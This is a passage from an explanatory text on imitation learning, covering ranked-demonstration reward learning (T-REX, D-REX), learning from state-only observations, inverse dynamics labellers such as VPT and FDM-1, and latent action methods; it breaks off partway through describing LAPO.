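One source of that information is a ranking of the demonstrations. In 2019 Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced T-REX in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. The method takes demonstrations ranked from worst to best, with or without recorded actions, and trains a network to give each state a reward. If R(i) and R(j) are the total rewards that the network gives to trajectories i and j, the predicted probability that j ranks higher is

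exp(R(j)) / [exp(R(i)) + exp(R(j))]

This is noisy rationality with β = 1, applied to ranking trajectories. A trajectory whose total reward is one point higher than another's should rank above it 73% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards until the predictions fit the ranking. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, because it would give every comparison a probability of one half.

The hope is that a reward learned from ranked demonstrations still holds for behaviour better than the best of them. If three beginners walk a robot 10, 20 and 30 metres before it falls, a reward for distance fits the ranking, and it would give a 60-metre walk a higher score than the 30-metre one.

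A follow-up from the same year removes the need for someone to rank anything. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, call their method D-REX:

1. Clone the demonstrator.
2. Run the clone with different amounts of noise. In the Atari games, it took a random action on 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of steps, with 20 runs at each level.
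3. Rank the runs by noise, with the least noisy at the top.
4. Learn a reward from this ranking as T-REX does, and train a new policy on it.

The T-REX and D-REX experiments both used demonstrations from partly trained game-playing agents. T-REX received 12 per game, ranked by their true scores, and D-REX received 10 unranked ones. The screen images given to T-REX's reward network left out the score and the number of lives.

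| Game | T-REX: best demonstration | T-REX: learner | D-REX: best demonstration | D-REX: learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

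T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games, and D-REX did so in six of seven. D-REX also beat the best demonstration on two simulated robots, though GAIL scored higher than D-REX on one of them. These are large improvements for methods that never see the true reward during training. However, each figure comes from the best of three training runs, judged by the true score, so a user without that score would not know which run to keep.

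These failures show that a ranking can miss part of the goal. In Pong, the better demonstrations tended to be longer, so T-REX learned to prefer long games, and its player dragged them out without a decisive win or loss. D-REX's huge score in Q*bert comes from a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. That score beats the demonstrator's, but a person who wanted to see the game played well might not consider it better play.

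T-REX also depends less on perfect rankings than these tests suggest. On a simulated hopping robot, it worked about as well until roughly 15% of the pairwise comparisons were wrong. When online workers compared videos of the Atari demonstrations, the majority chose correctly for 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and the learner still outperformed the demonstrator in five of eight games. In another test, beginners supplied the demonstrations, which were ranked by their true scores. T-REX clearly beat the best human attempt in three games, but not in Montezuma's Revenge or Ms Pacman.

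#### What the noise ranking assumes

D-REX replaces the human ranking with the assumption that the more randomly the clone acts, the worse it does. This was close to true on average in the tested games and robots. Pan and colleagues point out that the assumption may not hold in more complex tasks. They also criticise both methods for training on a fixed learned reward, which may be wrong in states that the demonstrations never reached.

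D-REX's assumption that noisier runs are worse is misleading when all the demonstrators make the same mistake. Suppose every driver in the data rolls through stop signs. The clone does too, but random actions occasionally make it stop. Stopping is then more common in the noisier runs, which D-REX ranks lower, so the learned reward may penalise it. The method can remove a demonstrator's random slips, but it is likely to treat a consistent bad habit as part of the goal. A person ranking the same drives could put the ones with stops at the top.

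Brown and colleagues give a condition under which improvement is certain. Let e be the largest error of the learned reward in any state and γ the discount factor. The learner outperforms the demonstrations if

J(best) − J(demonstrations) > d + 2e/(1 − γ)

where d measures how far the trained policy's pattern of visits differs from the best policy's. With γ = 0.99 and an error of at most 0.01 per state, the last term is 2 points. If a perfect run earns 50 points and d is negligible, a demonstrator who averages 45 leaves enough room for guaranteed improvement, but one who averages 49 doesn't. A poor demonstrator is easier to beat, as one would expect. In practice nobody can check the condition, because measuring e requires the true reward.

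The analysis also suggests why rankings are informative. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, each random comparison halves the set of possible weights on average, so seven comparisons remove about 99% of it. This is a best case, because real comparisons are not random and often repeat what earlier ones showed.

### Practising with a true reward

When a task comes with a score, the learner doesn't need to infer the goal. It can use the demonstrations as a head start and find out by practice where the expert was wrong. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* does this with recordings that contain only states. Its algorithm, DIIQN, infers the expert's likely actions by observing the effects of its own. It also continually compares its performance with the guidance in the recordings, and relies on its own experience when that guidance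 isn't useful.

DIIQN scored up to 130% higher than DQN, a standard reinforcement learning method that trained without the expert recordings. That figure measures how much the recordings helped, not DIIQN's margin over the expert. In the same experiments, DIIQN consistently outperformed earlier methods of its kind, which could not exceed the expert.

A learner can also use corrections. When a person takes over from a robot that is about to drop a cup, they show that they prefer their own next move to the robot's, which gives the learner a comparison. A learner that only copies the corrections is doing something close to DAgger, and its target is still the expert's level of skill. To exceed that level, it also needs information about how its runs turned out.

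The robotics company Physical Intelligence combined these ingredients in π*0.6, a general-purpose robot model from November 2025. The robot learns from demonstrations and then practises real tasks, while people mark each run as a success or failure and step in when necessary. A second network learns to predict how far each situation is from success. Each action in the training data is labelled "good" if it turned out better than the second network predicted, and "bad" otherwise, with human corrections always counted as good. The policy trains on both kinds of action, with the label as an extra input, and always receives the "good" label when deployed.

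This lets the model learn from failures without copying them. The company reported that on some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso, practice more than doubled successful runs per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Both measures depend on what the people marking the runs counted as success. If they had marked runs as successful even when the robot spilled coffee, practice would not have trained it to avoid spills.

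## What is lost when only states are recorded?

Most of the methods described so far need a record of the expert's actions at each step. A video of a car filmed from the pavement shows where the car went, but not how the driver turned the wheel or pressed the pedals. Learning from state-only demonstrations like this one is also called *learning from observation*. It is attractive because videos of people doing things are plentiful, while logs of motor commands are scarce. However, some facts about the expert are missing from such recordings, and more footage does not supply them.

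### Choices that leave no trace

When two sequences of actions produce the same states, a state-only recording provides no basis for preferring either. Suppose a person lifts a glass with either a light or a firm grip, and the glass follows the same path both times. If the true goal includes gripping no harder than necessary, the light grip is better, but the recorded states are identical. Kidambi, Chang and Sun (2021) point out in *MobILE* that, without further assumptions, a learner cannot learn to minimise a cost that depends on the action.

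The same problem affects effort and safety checks. A driver who glances over their shoulder before changing lanes usually finds the lane empty, and the car then moves as it would have without the glance. A learner that never checks can therefore match nearly all of the footage.

Better recording equipment helps with some of this. A pressure sensor on the glass would make grip force part of the state, and a camera inside the car would record the glance. Other choices are harder to capture. *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot hand that has more joints than it needs, so it can make the same change of pose with countless combinations of joint forces.

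Things other than the expert's actions also affect what happens on screen. A car may drift left because the driver steers or because the wind pushes it. *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* (Nam, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways information is lost. Different combinations of actions and outside causes can produce the same physical change, so even a viewer who knew every physical change exactly could not always work out the action. Different physical changes can also look the same on camera.

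### Working backwards from effect to cause

A natural response is to train an *inverse dynamics model*, which infers the action from the states before and after it. Sun, Vemula and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone*, use Bayes' rule to show what is wrong with this in general. If s′ is the next state and T(s′|s,a) the probability of reaching it, then

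P(a|s,s′) = T(s′|s,a) × π(a|s) / Σ T(s′|s,b) × π(b|s)

where the sum runs over all actions b. The formula contains π, the policy of whoever produced the data. In the glass example, both grips are certain to lift the glass, so T cancels and the answer is just π(a|s). If the learner practises with both grips equally often, its model will put the chance of a light grip at 50%, even if the expert uses one 90% of the time. To get the right figure, the learner would have to train its model on the expert's actions, which are exactly what the video lacks.

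The policy drops out of the formula only if the dynamics are injective, meaning that different actions always lead to different next states. Kidambi and colleagues point out that an environment without randomness can still fail this condition, as the glass example shows.

Randomness can also make a good choice and a lucky one look alike. A driver who overtakes before a blind bend and meets nobody may leave the same recording as one who knew the road was clear. Over many trips the reckless driver would sometimes crash, but the learner can use this to tell the two apart only if the crashes are in the data.

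### Videos of successes

People rarely post their failures. Suppose 1,000 people each cut down a tree next to a house, half with a careful method that succeeds 95% of the time and half with a reckless one that succeeds 50% of the time. Only those who succeed post a video. (The numbers are invented.)

| Method | Attempts | Successes, posted | Failures, not posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 500 | 475 | 25 |
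| Reckless | 500 | 250 | 250 |

Of the 725 videos, 250 (about 34%) show the reckless method, and none shows it failing. A viewer who assumed the videos were a fair sample would conclude that both methods always work.

This selection can help an imitator. It raises the careful method's share from 50% to 66%, so a learner that uses each method as often as it appears in the videos would succeed 79% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the original 1,000 people. But the benefit depends on how often people try each method. If they try the reckless method ten times as often as the careful one because it is quicker, it appears in 84% of the videos.

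Recording the actions would not bring back the missing failures, but it would at least let the learner tell the methods apart if they look the same on camera. They might look the same if they differed in how carefully each person had checked the trunk for rot.

### Two parts of the mismatch

Yang and colleagues worked out how much a learner loses by matching states alone. They measure mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q), which is the average of log(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P. It is zero only when P and Q are the same. Let ρ stand for the occupancy measure, with L for the learner and E for the expert. If both act in an environment with the same dynamics, then

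D[ρ_L(s,a)‖ρ_E(s,a)] = D[ρ_L(s,s′)‖ρ_E(s,s′)] + D[ρ_L(a|s,s′)‖ρ_E(a|s,s′)]

The left side is the mismatch between learner and expert in states and actions, which GAIL is designed to reduce when the actions are available. The right side has two parts. The state-transition part compares how often the learner and expert make each move from one state to the next, and the inverse-dynamics part compares the actions behind those moves.

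The proof starts by adding the next state s′ to the left side. This does not change its value, because the factor T(s′|s,a) is the same for learner and expert and cancels in the ratio. The joint probability of s, a and s′ is the probability of the transition from s to s′ times the probability of the action given that transition, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum.

State matching reduces the state-transition part and leaves the inverse-dynamics part untouched. If the expert grips the glass lightly 90% of the time and the learner does so 50% of the time, the state-transition part is zero and the inverse-dynamics part is

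0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) = 0.51

Whether this matters depends on the reward. If the reward depends only on states and transitions, a learner whose state-transition part is zero earns the same return as the expert, even if it acts differently. But if a light grip earns one point, the expert averages 0.9 points and the learner 0.5, and the video doesn't show this difference. When only one action can produce each transition, the inverse-dynamics part is always zero, and matching states is as good as matching states and actions.

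### Matching states by practising

The standard way to reduce the state-transition part is GAIfO (generative adversarial imitation from observation), an adaptation of GAIL that Torabi, Warnell and Stone introduced in 2018. *Sample-efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (Torabi, Geiger and colleagues, 2019) explains that GAIfO trains a policy and a discriminator in turn, as GAIL does. GAIfO's discriminator sees pairs of successive states instead of state-action pairs, so the policy learns to produce transitions that look like the expert's.

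The learner knows its own actions, so it can find out by trial and error which ones reproduce the expert's state transitions, without having to infer which actions the expert took.

By practising, a learner can also discover some of what the tree videos leave out. If the two methods look identical on screen, a learner that tries the reckless one finds that half of those runs end with a tree on the house. No video shows that outcome, so matching the videos pushes the learner towards the careful method. If the methods look different, the learner has to match the reckless one too. A learner that minimises the total difference in probabilities between its own runs and the videos would then use the reckless method in about 31% of runs, even after seeing it fail.

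GAIfO needs many samples. According to Torabi and colleagues, an experiment took thousands of rounds with several runs in each, so the method had been limited to simulation. They replaced its general-purpose reinforcement learning with a method that fits a linear model of the dynamics at each time step and uses it to improve the controller. The modified version learned a reaching task with a six-jointed robot arm from fewer samples.

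#### Adding variety to the actions

Yang and colleagues also tried to shrink the inverse-dynamics part, which they could not measure without the expert's actions. They proved that, once the transitions match, this part is at most a constant minus the entropy (a measure of variety) of the learner's states and actions. Their method, IDDM, therefore adds a reward for higher entropy to GAIfO's objective.

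In the glass example, this is hedging. The inverse-dynamics part is 2.30 for a learner that always grips firmly, 0.11 for one that always grips lightly, and 0.51 for one that alternates. Alternating avoids the worst result, but the learner still does not find out that the expert preferred a light grip.

A test in a small grid world fits the theory well. The experimenters varied how many actions, such as walking or jumping, moved the learner to the same neighbouring square. With one action per move, GAIfO did as well as GAIL, which had access to the expert's actions. As the number of actions per move grew, GAIfO fell further behind GAIL, and IDDM performed between the two.

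Yang and colleagues also compared the methods on simulated control tasks. These are the average returns on the four hardest:

| Task | GAIfO | IDDM | GAIL, with expert actions | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | 4,241 | 9,360 | 9,175 | 9,319 |
| Hopper | 1,021 | 3,301 | 3,250 | 3,646 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,955 | 5,699 | 6,279 | 5,989 |
| Ant | −1,415 | 2,800 | 5,509 | 5,747 |

IDDM recovered most of what GAIfO lost on all four tasks, though on the four-legged Ant it reached only about half of GAIL's return. The inverse-dynamics part is probably not the whole explanation. The three walking and running tasks mainly reward forward movement, which is visible in the states, so GAIfO could not have scored −1,415 on Ant if it had matched the expert's transitions. It must have failed to match even the states, and a reward for variety may have helped simply by making the learner explore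 more.

#### One step at a time

GAIfO came without a guarantee on how much practice it needs. Sun and colleagues supplied one for a different algorithm, FAIL (forward adversarial imitation learning), which learns a separate policy for each time step. To learn the policy for step h, it does the following:

1. Run the policies already learned for the earlier steps, take a random action at step h and record what the learner observes next. Repeat this many times.
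2. Look for a policy whose next observations a discriminator cannot distinguish from the expert's at step h + 1. Weighting the random actions by how often a candidate policy would take them makes it possible to evaluate every candidate on the same data.
3. Fix that policy and go on to the next step.

The discriminators must be powerful enough to detect real differences between the expert and the learner, but not so powerful that they can memorise the data. Camera images rarely repeat exactly, so an unrestricted discriminator could separate the expert's images from the learner's by memorising them, even if the two policies were identical.

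Suppose the learner is penalized only at the last step, by at most one. With K actions and enough demonstrations, about K × H/ε² practice runs bring the learner within H² × ε of the expert, ignoring logarithms, plus an error that depends on how well the discriminators suit the task and that more data does not remove. Sun and colleagues show that this extra error disappears if the expert will take over for one step from states the learner has reached, even without revealing the action.

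The bound does not depend on how many different observations there are, which is essential when the observations are images. But for 50 steps and two actions, the bound requires more than 60 billion runs to get H² × ε down to 0.1, ignoring constants. In experiments, a million samples were enough for FAIL to beat a version of GAIL without actions on a simulated reaching task. On a swimming task with runs twice as long, the GAIL variant sometimes did better, which Sun and colleagues attribute to FAIL's need for a new policy at every step.

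FAIL's advantage was clearest in two tasks scored only by whether the arm reached its target. The GAIL variant compared states averaged over a whole run, which discards their order. An arm that spends 25 steps at the target and then 25 at its starting point has the same average as one that does the reverse, but only the second finishes at the target.

State-only recordings can also greatly reduce trial and error. Sun and colleagues consider a maze that forks in two at each of H steps and never leads the learner back to a place it has already visited. A reinforcement learner without demonstrations may need on the order of 2^H runs to find the best path. With one recording of the expert's states, a learner can try an action at each fork and switch to the other if it doesn't arrive where the expert did. For 20 steps, that means about 20 runs instead of roughly a million.

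#### Learning what the controls do

MobILE, the method of Kidambi and colleagues, learns a *forward model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. Unlike an inverse model, a forward model has one right answer whatever policy produced the data, with or without randomness. In each round, the learner runs its current policy, adds the results to its data and refits the model. It then looks for a policy that solves

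minimise over π the maximum over f of [average of f(s) − b(s,a) under π] − [average of f(s) for the expert]

The learner computes the average under π inside the model, so this search needs no further practice. Each f is a possible cost function, and the maximum selects the one that best distinguishes the learner from the expert by assigning higher costs to states that the learner visits more often. The bonus b is large where the model is uncertain, which the experimenters estimated from how much two separately trained networks disagreed. In those states, the bonus cancels the penalty for leaving the expert's states. As the learner explores them, the bonus shrinks and the penalty returns.

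For a problem with S states and A actions, small enough to write as a table, the best policy found in T practice runs falls short of the expert by at most about

H³ × S × √A / √T + H × √(log F / N)

where N is the number of expert samples and F the number of possible costs. More demonstrations shrink only the term with N, and more practice shrinks mainly the term with T. Keeping the practice term constant requires T to grow in proportion to the number of actions.

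Kidambi and colleagues tested MobILE on five simulated tasks, using 10 expert trajectories for all but one of them. It matched or beat both behaviour cloning and GAIL, although those methods had the expert's actions. Without the bonus, MobILE learned more slowly or failed. In a version of the pole-balancing task with random disturbances, MobILE still succeeded but behaviour cloning failed. The summary scores somewhat overstate how well every method would perform in practice, because they use the best policy from each training run, and a user without the true reward could not identify that policy.

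### How much practice is unavoidable?

A learner can't use state-only recordings if it has no practice and no other data about its own controls. For example, two cars might be identical except that the steering of one is reversed. Experts who know their cars would produce the same videos in both. The videos therefore don't show which car the learner is in, and any policy that steers correctly in one car steers the wrong way in the other.

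Kidambi and colleagues use a similar idea to prove that imitation can be much harder when actions aren't recorded. In their construction, a run consists of a single choice among A actions, followed by one new state. This is like a machine with A buttons and a dial, where pressing a button moves the dial to a random reading with a variance of one. The average reading is Δ for one button and zero for the others. Higher readings are better, and the expert always presses the best button.

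Unlimited state-only demonstrations reveal Δ exactly, but not which button produces it. The learner has to find the button by trying them. Distinguishing an average of 0.1 from zero takes on the order of 100 presses per button, so searching through 1,000 buttons takes on the order of 100,000 presses. If the demonstrations included actions, a learner that knew the expert always pressed the same button would need only one demonstration.

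Over T tries with A possible actions, any algorithm can lose a total of at least about √(A × T) compared with the expert, however many state-only demonstrations it has. Its average loss per try is then √(A/T), so reducing this to ε takes about A/ε² tries. When the actions are recorded, the number of demonstrations that cloning needs grows only with a power of log A.

The gap between learning with and without the expert's actions is exponential in the sense that A, the number of actions, is exponential in log A. The term does not refer to the length of the task or the number of states. For a robot with five settings per joint, each new joint multiplies A by five but adds only a fixed amount to log A. Seven joints give 78,125 actions, whose natural logarithm is about 11.

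The comparison is limited because practice runs and demonstrations can take very different amounts of time and effort. It also assumes that trying one button reveals nothing about the others. But on a real robot, similar torques usually have similar effects, so the learner can generalise from the ones it has tried.

The learner's losses also depend on how it explores. If it always pressed the button with the best readings so far, a few unlucky early readings could make it abandon the right button permanently. Pressing a random button now and then prevents this, but wastes many tries on buttons the learner already knows are bad. In the worst case, the total loss over T tries grows like T^(2/3) with random exploration, compared with √T for a method that favors buttons it is uncertain about. After a million tries, that is a factor of ten, ignoring constants. MobILE's bonus is meant to direct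 exploration toward uncertainty in this way.

#### Newer bounds

More recent theory replaces the number of actions with a measure of how much the actions have in common. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) studies environments where the transition probabilities and the reward are linear functions of d known features. The learner sees only the features that determine the reward. If those features depend only on the state, the setting includes state-only demonstrations. The effective horizon H depends on how quickly future rewards lose value.

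| Quantity needed to come within ε of the expert | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Expert samples | W² × H² / ε² | W² × H² / ε² |
| Practice runs | d³ × H^4.5 × log A / ε² | d × H² / ε² |

W limits the size of the reward's weights, and the table leaves out constants and minor logarithms. Li and colleagues list both lower bounds in their review of earlier results. For expert samples, the bounds agree, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. For practice, both bounds grow with 1/ε², so halving the allowed shortfall takes about four times as many runs. But with 10 features and a horizon of 100, the upper bound is at least ten million times the lower one. The number of actions now enters only through its logarithm, so large action sets are much more manageable if the features describe them well.

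The lower bound on practice holds even with unlimited expert data, so Moulin and colleagues conclude that purely offline learning is impossible in this setting, where the learner has only the expert's states and features. Cloning needs no practice when the expert's actions are also recorded. According to Burnwal and colleagues, offline methods for state-only demonstrations avoid the problem by adding a second set of recordings, containing the learner's own states and actions, from which it can learn what its controls do.

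## How can missing actions be filled in from video?

An inverse dynamics model, or *labeller*, can fill in a missing action if the action has a visible effect. In a driving game, for example, the road swings left on the screen when the player steers right. The learner then clones the inferred actions, called *pseudo-labels*, as if they were recorded ones. A labeller can't distinguish a firm grip on a glass from a light one, but actions made with a steering wheel, keyboard or mouse usually have clear visible effects.

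### From random practice to paid players

The labeller needs examples of its own, in which the actions are known. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, had the learner produce them. Their method, BCO, works as follows:

1. The learner takes random actions and records the state before and after each one.
2. A network learns to predict the action from the two states.
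3. The network gives each transition in the expert's state-only demonstrations its most likely action.
4. The learner clones the result.
5. If more practice is possible, the learner runs its new policy, adds what happened to the labeller's data and goes back to step 2.

Without step 5, all the practice comes before the demonstrations and doesn't depend on the task, so the same labeller can serve for many tasks. For example, in a reaching task, the labeller received only the arm's position, not the target's. Practice took 1,000 steps for balancing a pole and 500,000 for the Ant robot. GAIL needed at least 40 times as many steps to do equally well, even though it had the expert's actions. BCO nearly matched GAIL's final performance on Ant. It did worse than the other methods at driving an underpowered car up a hill, possibly because random actions seldom take the car far up the slope, so the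 labeller had few examples of fast driving to learn from.

Random practice doesn't work in a game like Minecraft, where players gather materials and build tools from them. Cutting a log out of a tree takes 60 consecutive presses of the attack button, or three seconds of play. A player who pressed it at random half the time would succeed once in 2^60 attempts, so the labeller's training data would never include a log being cut. Step 5 doesn't help until the clone can cut logs.

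On the web, by contrast, one random click often leads somewhere new. *Watch and Learn* (2026), a project on computer use, still collects its labeller's data this way, using a program that opens a random web page and picks its own actions, about 45% of them clicks and 20% scrolls.

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) paid people to play Minecraft while software recorded their screens, keypresses and mouse movements. They trained a model on 1,962 hours of this play to infer the actions from the video. It predicted keypresses with 90.6% accuracy and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movements. They then found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft videos online and removed segments that showed a streamer's face or a logo, or came from other versions or modes of the game, which left about 70,000 hours. They used the model to fill in the actions in these videos, and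 trained a network with half a billion parameters to imitate them.

The clone learned to fell trees, swim, hunt animals and make crafting tables, which are the first step towards most tools. A skilled player needs about 50 seconds and 970 actions to make a crafting table. The clone made 0.19 of them per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. Some of this gap may reflect the goals of the people in the videos, since the clone had no instructions and copied the mixture of things they did. Further cloning on videos of the first minutes of a game raised the number of crafting tables 2.5-fold. Further cloning on recordings of paid players building a house led the clone to make wooden and stone tools, which the original clone had never made.

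#### What reinforcement learning added

Baker and colleagues next trained the model to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, rewarding it for each item needed along the way. A network that started from random settings received almost no reward and never reliably collected logs. A model that started from the clone learned to build furnaces but couldn't smelt iron in them. When the clone was first given extra training on early-game videos, the resulting model made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of runs, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. For human players with the same goal, the corresponding rates were 57%, 15% and 12%.

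The model was the first program to make diamond tools in Minecraft, after about 1.3 million runs of reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting too far from the clone's behaviour. Without the penalty, it got no further than logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. Skills such as using a furnace earn no reward until a player has iron ore to smelt, so training on the early steps probably overwrote them before they became useful. The videos had supplied skills that random exploration would not have found, and the reward then trained the model to use them in the right order.

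### Why labelling is easier than acting

Baker and colleagues found that their labeller needed about a hundredth as much data as a policy cloned from the same recordings, even though the labeller takes more inputs. Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for the difference in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*.

The labeller, which infers the missing actions, often has a simpler rule to learn than the policy does. If a figure in a maze moves from column 3 to column 4, the action was "right", and this holds in every maze, wherever the exit is. A policy has to know which way to turn at each position. In experiments on mazes of up to 50 by 50 squares, a linear model learned to label perfectly once it had enough data, while a linear policy never learned to solve the maze. The simple rule depends on the expert never walking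 into a wall, because a figure that bumps into one stays where it is, and its position doesn't show which direction it tried.

The other reason is that the next state removes much of the uncertainty about the action. On an open grid with the exit at the bottom right, going right and going down can be equally good. If the expert chooses between them by tossing a coin, nobody can predict its action from the current square, but the next square shows which one it took. When Morin and colleagues made the expert more random in this way, policies cloned from a few labelled examples earned less reward, while policies cloned from pseudo-labels were hardly affected.

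A labeller can also use frames from well after the action. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *D2E*, measured how much this matters by training labellers for six video games with different amounts of look-ahead:

| Look-ahead | Keyboard accuracy | Correlation with true sideways mouse movement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 0.11 |
| 50 milliseconds | 49% | 0.80 |
| 100 milliseconds | 73% | 0.80 |
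| 200 milliseconds | 74% | 0.89 |

Without future frames, the labeller has to predict the next action from past frames, as a policy does. Adding a tenth of a second of future video gives most of the improvement, because a keypress takes about that long to show on the screen.

The advantage of pseudo-labels varies with the environment. Morin and colleagues compared them with plain cloning on 16 simple video games, using the same labelled data for both. Pseudo-labels were far better in nine games and made little or no difference in the rest. The benefit tended to be larger in games where the figure moves only when the player moves it. Momentum, gravity or a moving platform can move the figure without a keypress, which makes the player's actions harder to infer.

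### How label errors reach the policy

If the supply of video is unlimited, cloning the pseudo-labels leads to the policy

π̂(a|s) = Σ ĥ(a|s,s′) × v(s′|s)

where ĥ is the labeller, v(s′|s) is how often the videos go from state s to state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. Morin and colleagues prove that

average of D[π_E(a|s)‖π̂(a|s)] ≤ average of D[h(a|s,s′)‖ĥ(a|s,s′)]

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, π_E is the expert's policy and h is a perfect labeller for that expert's data. In words, the policy is at least as close to the expert as the labeller is to a perfect one.

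A policy trained on inferred actions can match the expert much more closely than those actions match the true ones, because the labeller's errors on different transitions may cancel. At a crossroads where the expert turns left half the time, a labeller that mistakes 10% of left turns for right turns, and 10% of right turns for left turns, still produces a policy that turns left half the time. If it only mistakes left turns for right turns, the policy turns left 45% of the time. Measured by KL divergence, the labeller's average error is then 0.053 and the policy's is 0.005.

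The bound covers only states that the expert visits, so a small error can still compound once the learner acts on its own. The formula also averages over outcomes without correcting them. As with an expert's own mistakes, when label errors are scattered, the right action is usually still the most common label, but the policy will learn an error that is consistent.

Baker and colleagues tested how good a labeller has to be by training several on different amounts of play, using each to label the same early-game videos, and training a new policy on each set of labels. Policies crafted nothing when their labeller was trained on less than 10 hours of play. Crafting then increased quickly until about 100 hours, with little or no gain after that. The researchers estimate that the necessary recordings cost about $2,000. This result concerns simple skills in one game, and a task that requires exact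 typing or aiming might keep benefiting from better labels.

### Labelling recordings of computer screens

A tenth of a second of video isn't always enough to identify an action. Pressing Cmd+C to copy text usually changes nothing on the screen, and the first sign of it may be the pasted text a minute later. If the labeller misses the keypress, the policy learns to paste without copying first.

Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, published in February 2026, describes FDM-1, which deals with this by labelling long stretches of video at once. FDM-1 learned to operate a computer from screen recordings. Its labeller trained on 40,000 hours of recordings by paid contractors, about 20 times as much as the Minecraft labeller had. FDM-1 itself trained on a portion of the company's 11 million hours of video.

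The labeller uses *masked diffusion*, which fills in the easy answers first:

1. Put blanks for the missing actions between the frames of the recording.
2. Have the network look at all the frames and estimate the probability of each possible action in each blank.
3. Fill in the blanks where it is most confident.
4. Repeat with those answers in place until no blanks remain.

A labeller that fills in every blank independently can produce inconsistent labels. If it is unclear which of two frames contains the press of a "K", the labeller may put the letter in both or in neither. The developer found that typing errors were extremely common with a simpler labeller of this kind. Masked diffusion can put the "K" in one blank and then use that label when filling in the other.

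Standard Intelligence reports that, in its own tests, training on pseudo-labelled video worked better than training on contractor recordings for hitting targets with the mouse, operating menus and buttons, and remembering symbols. The model learned typing and verbal memory more slowly from pseudo-labels, which the company attributes to errors by the labeller. That is plausible, because the next movement can correct a small mouse error, while one wrong letter makes a word incorrect. With 1% of letters wrong, only 55% of 60-character lines come out correct. The contractor dataset was much smaller, and training on it ended early because the data had started to repeat, so the comparison doesn't show that inferred actions are better than recorded ones.

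*Pixels to Play* (Yue, Green and colleagues, 2025) offers a fairer comparison, using policies that play 3D video games. One policy was trained on a tenth of the labelled recordings, one on that tenth plus pseudo-labelled videos, and one on all the labelled recordings. The last two were trained on the same number of frames. On recordings set aside for testing, the first policy gave the player's real actions a typical probability of about 71%. Adding pseudo-labelled video raised this to 93%, and the policy trained entirely on real labels did somewhat better still. Despite good predictions, the policy played badly until the researchers hid its past actions from it, because it had learned to repeat its previous action, like the drivers in the experiments on causal confusion.

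#### Error rates of labellers anyone can use

The research group p(doom) has released a model that labels user actions in Mac screen recordings, using ten screenshots that cover two seconds. Its paper, *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts*, reports an F1 score of 0.86 on 44 hand-checked clips. F1 combines the share of reported actions that are right with the share of real actions that the model finds. If the two were equal, 14% of its labels would be wrong and it would miss 14% of what the user did. The model gets the direction of mouse movements almost exactly right but explains only 66% of the variation in their size. It can confuse the Cmd and Ctrl keys, and it sometimes misses or falsely reports actions that have no visible effect.

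Choi and colleagues built a labeller meant to work on games outside its training data. To train it, 14 people recorded 335 hours of play in 31 games and other programs within a month. The labeller correctly identified between 61% and 86% of keypresses on six games from its training data. On the unseen shooter Battlefield 6, it identified 48%, compared with 62% for a labeller adapted to that game. On an unseen 2D adventure, it identified only 28%, but this was more than twice the score of the labeller adapted to that game. Its estimates of the size of mouse movements in Battlefield 6 were also off by a factor of more than three, since a video doesn't show how sensitive the player's mouse was. A short labelled sample at the start of the recording nearly eliminated this error.

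They then labelled 1,055 hours of YouTube gameplay and tested whether training on desktop play helps a model learn to control robots. All the models below had further training on robot data before the test.

| Test | No desktop play | Human recordings | Human recordings and pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling objects, LIBERO simulator | 84.8% | 96.6% | 92.2% |
| Handling objects, Meta-World simulator | 19.9% | 25.0% | 24.8% |
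| Navigation, CANVAS simulator | 75.3% | 75.3% | 83.3% |
| Picking up a cube, real robot arm | 70% | 80% | 80% |

The pseudo-labels improved navigation but worsened one object-handling result. Choi and colleagues suggest that handling objects depends on precise control, for which a few accurate examples are more useful than many noisy ones, while navigation depends more on planning. This fits the difference between typing and mouse control in FDM-1. But the evidence is limited to a few benchmarks, and each model had only 30 trials on the real robot. No single model in the table achieved both of the best scores, 96.6% and 83.3%.

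### Learning a code for actions

An ordinary labeller learns only from recordings with known actions, and the much larger supply of video plays no part in its training. *Latent action* methods use the video as well. They first invent a code for whatever changes between two frames, and work out afterwards which codes correspond to which real controls. Many of them build on LAPO, which Schmidt and Jiang introduced in 2023:

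1. Train two networks together on unlabelled video. The first looks at two successive frames and produces a short code z. The second receives only the earlier frame and the code, and tries to predict the later frame. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted frame and the real one.
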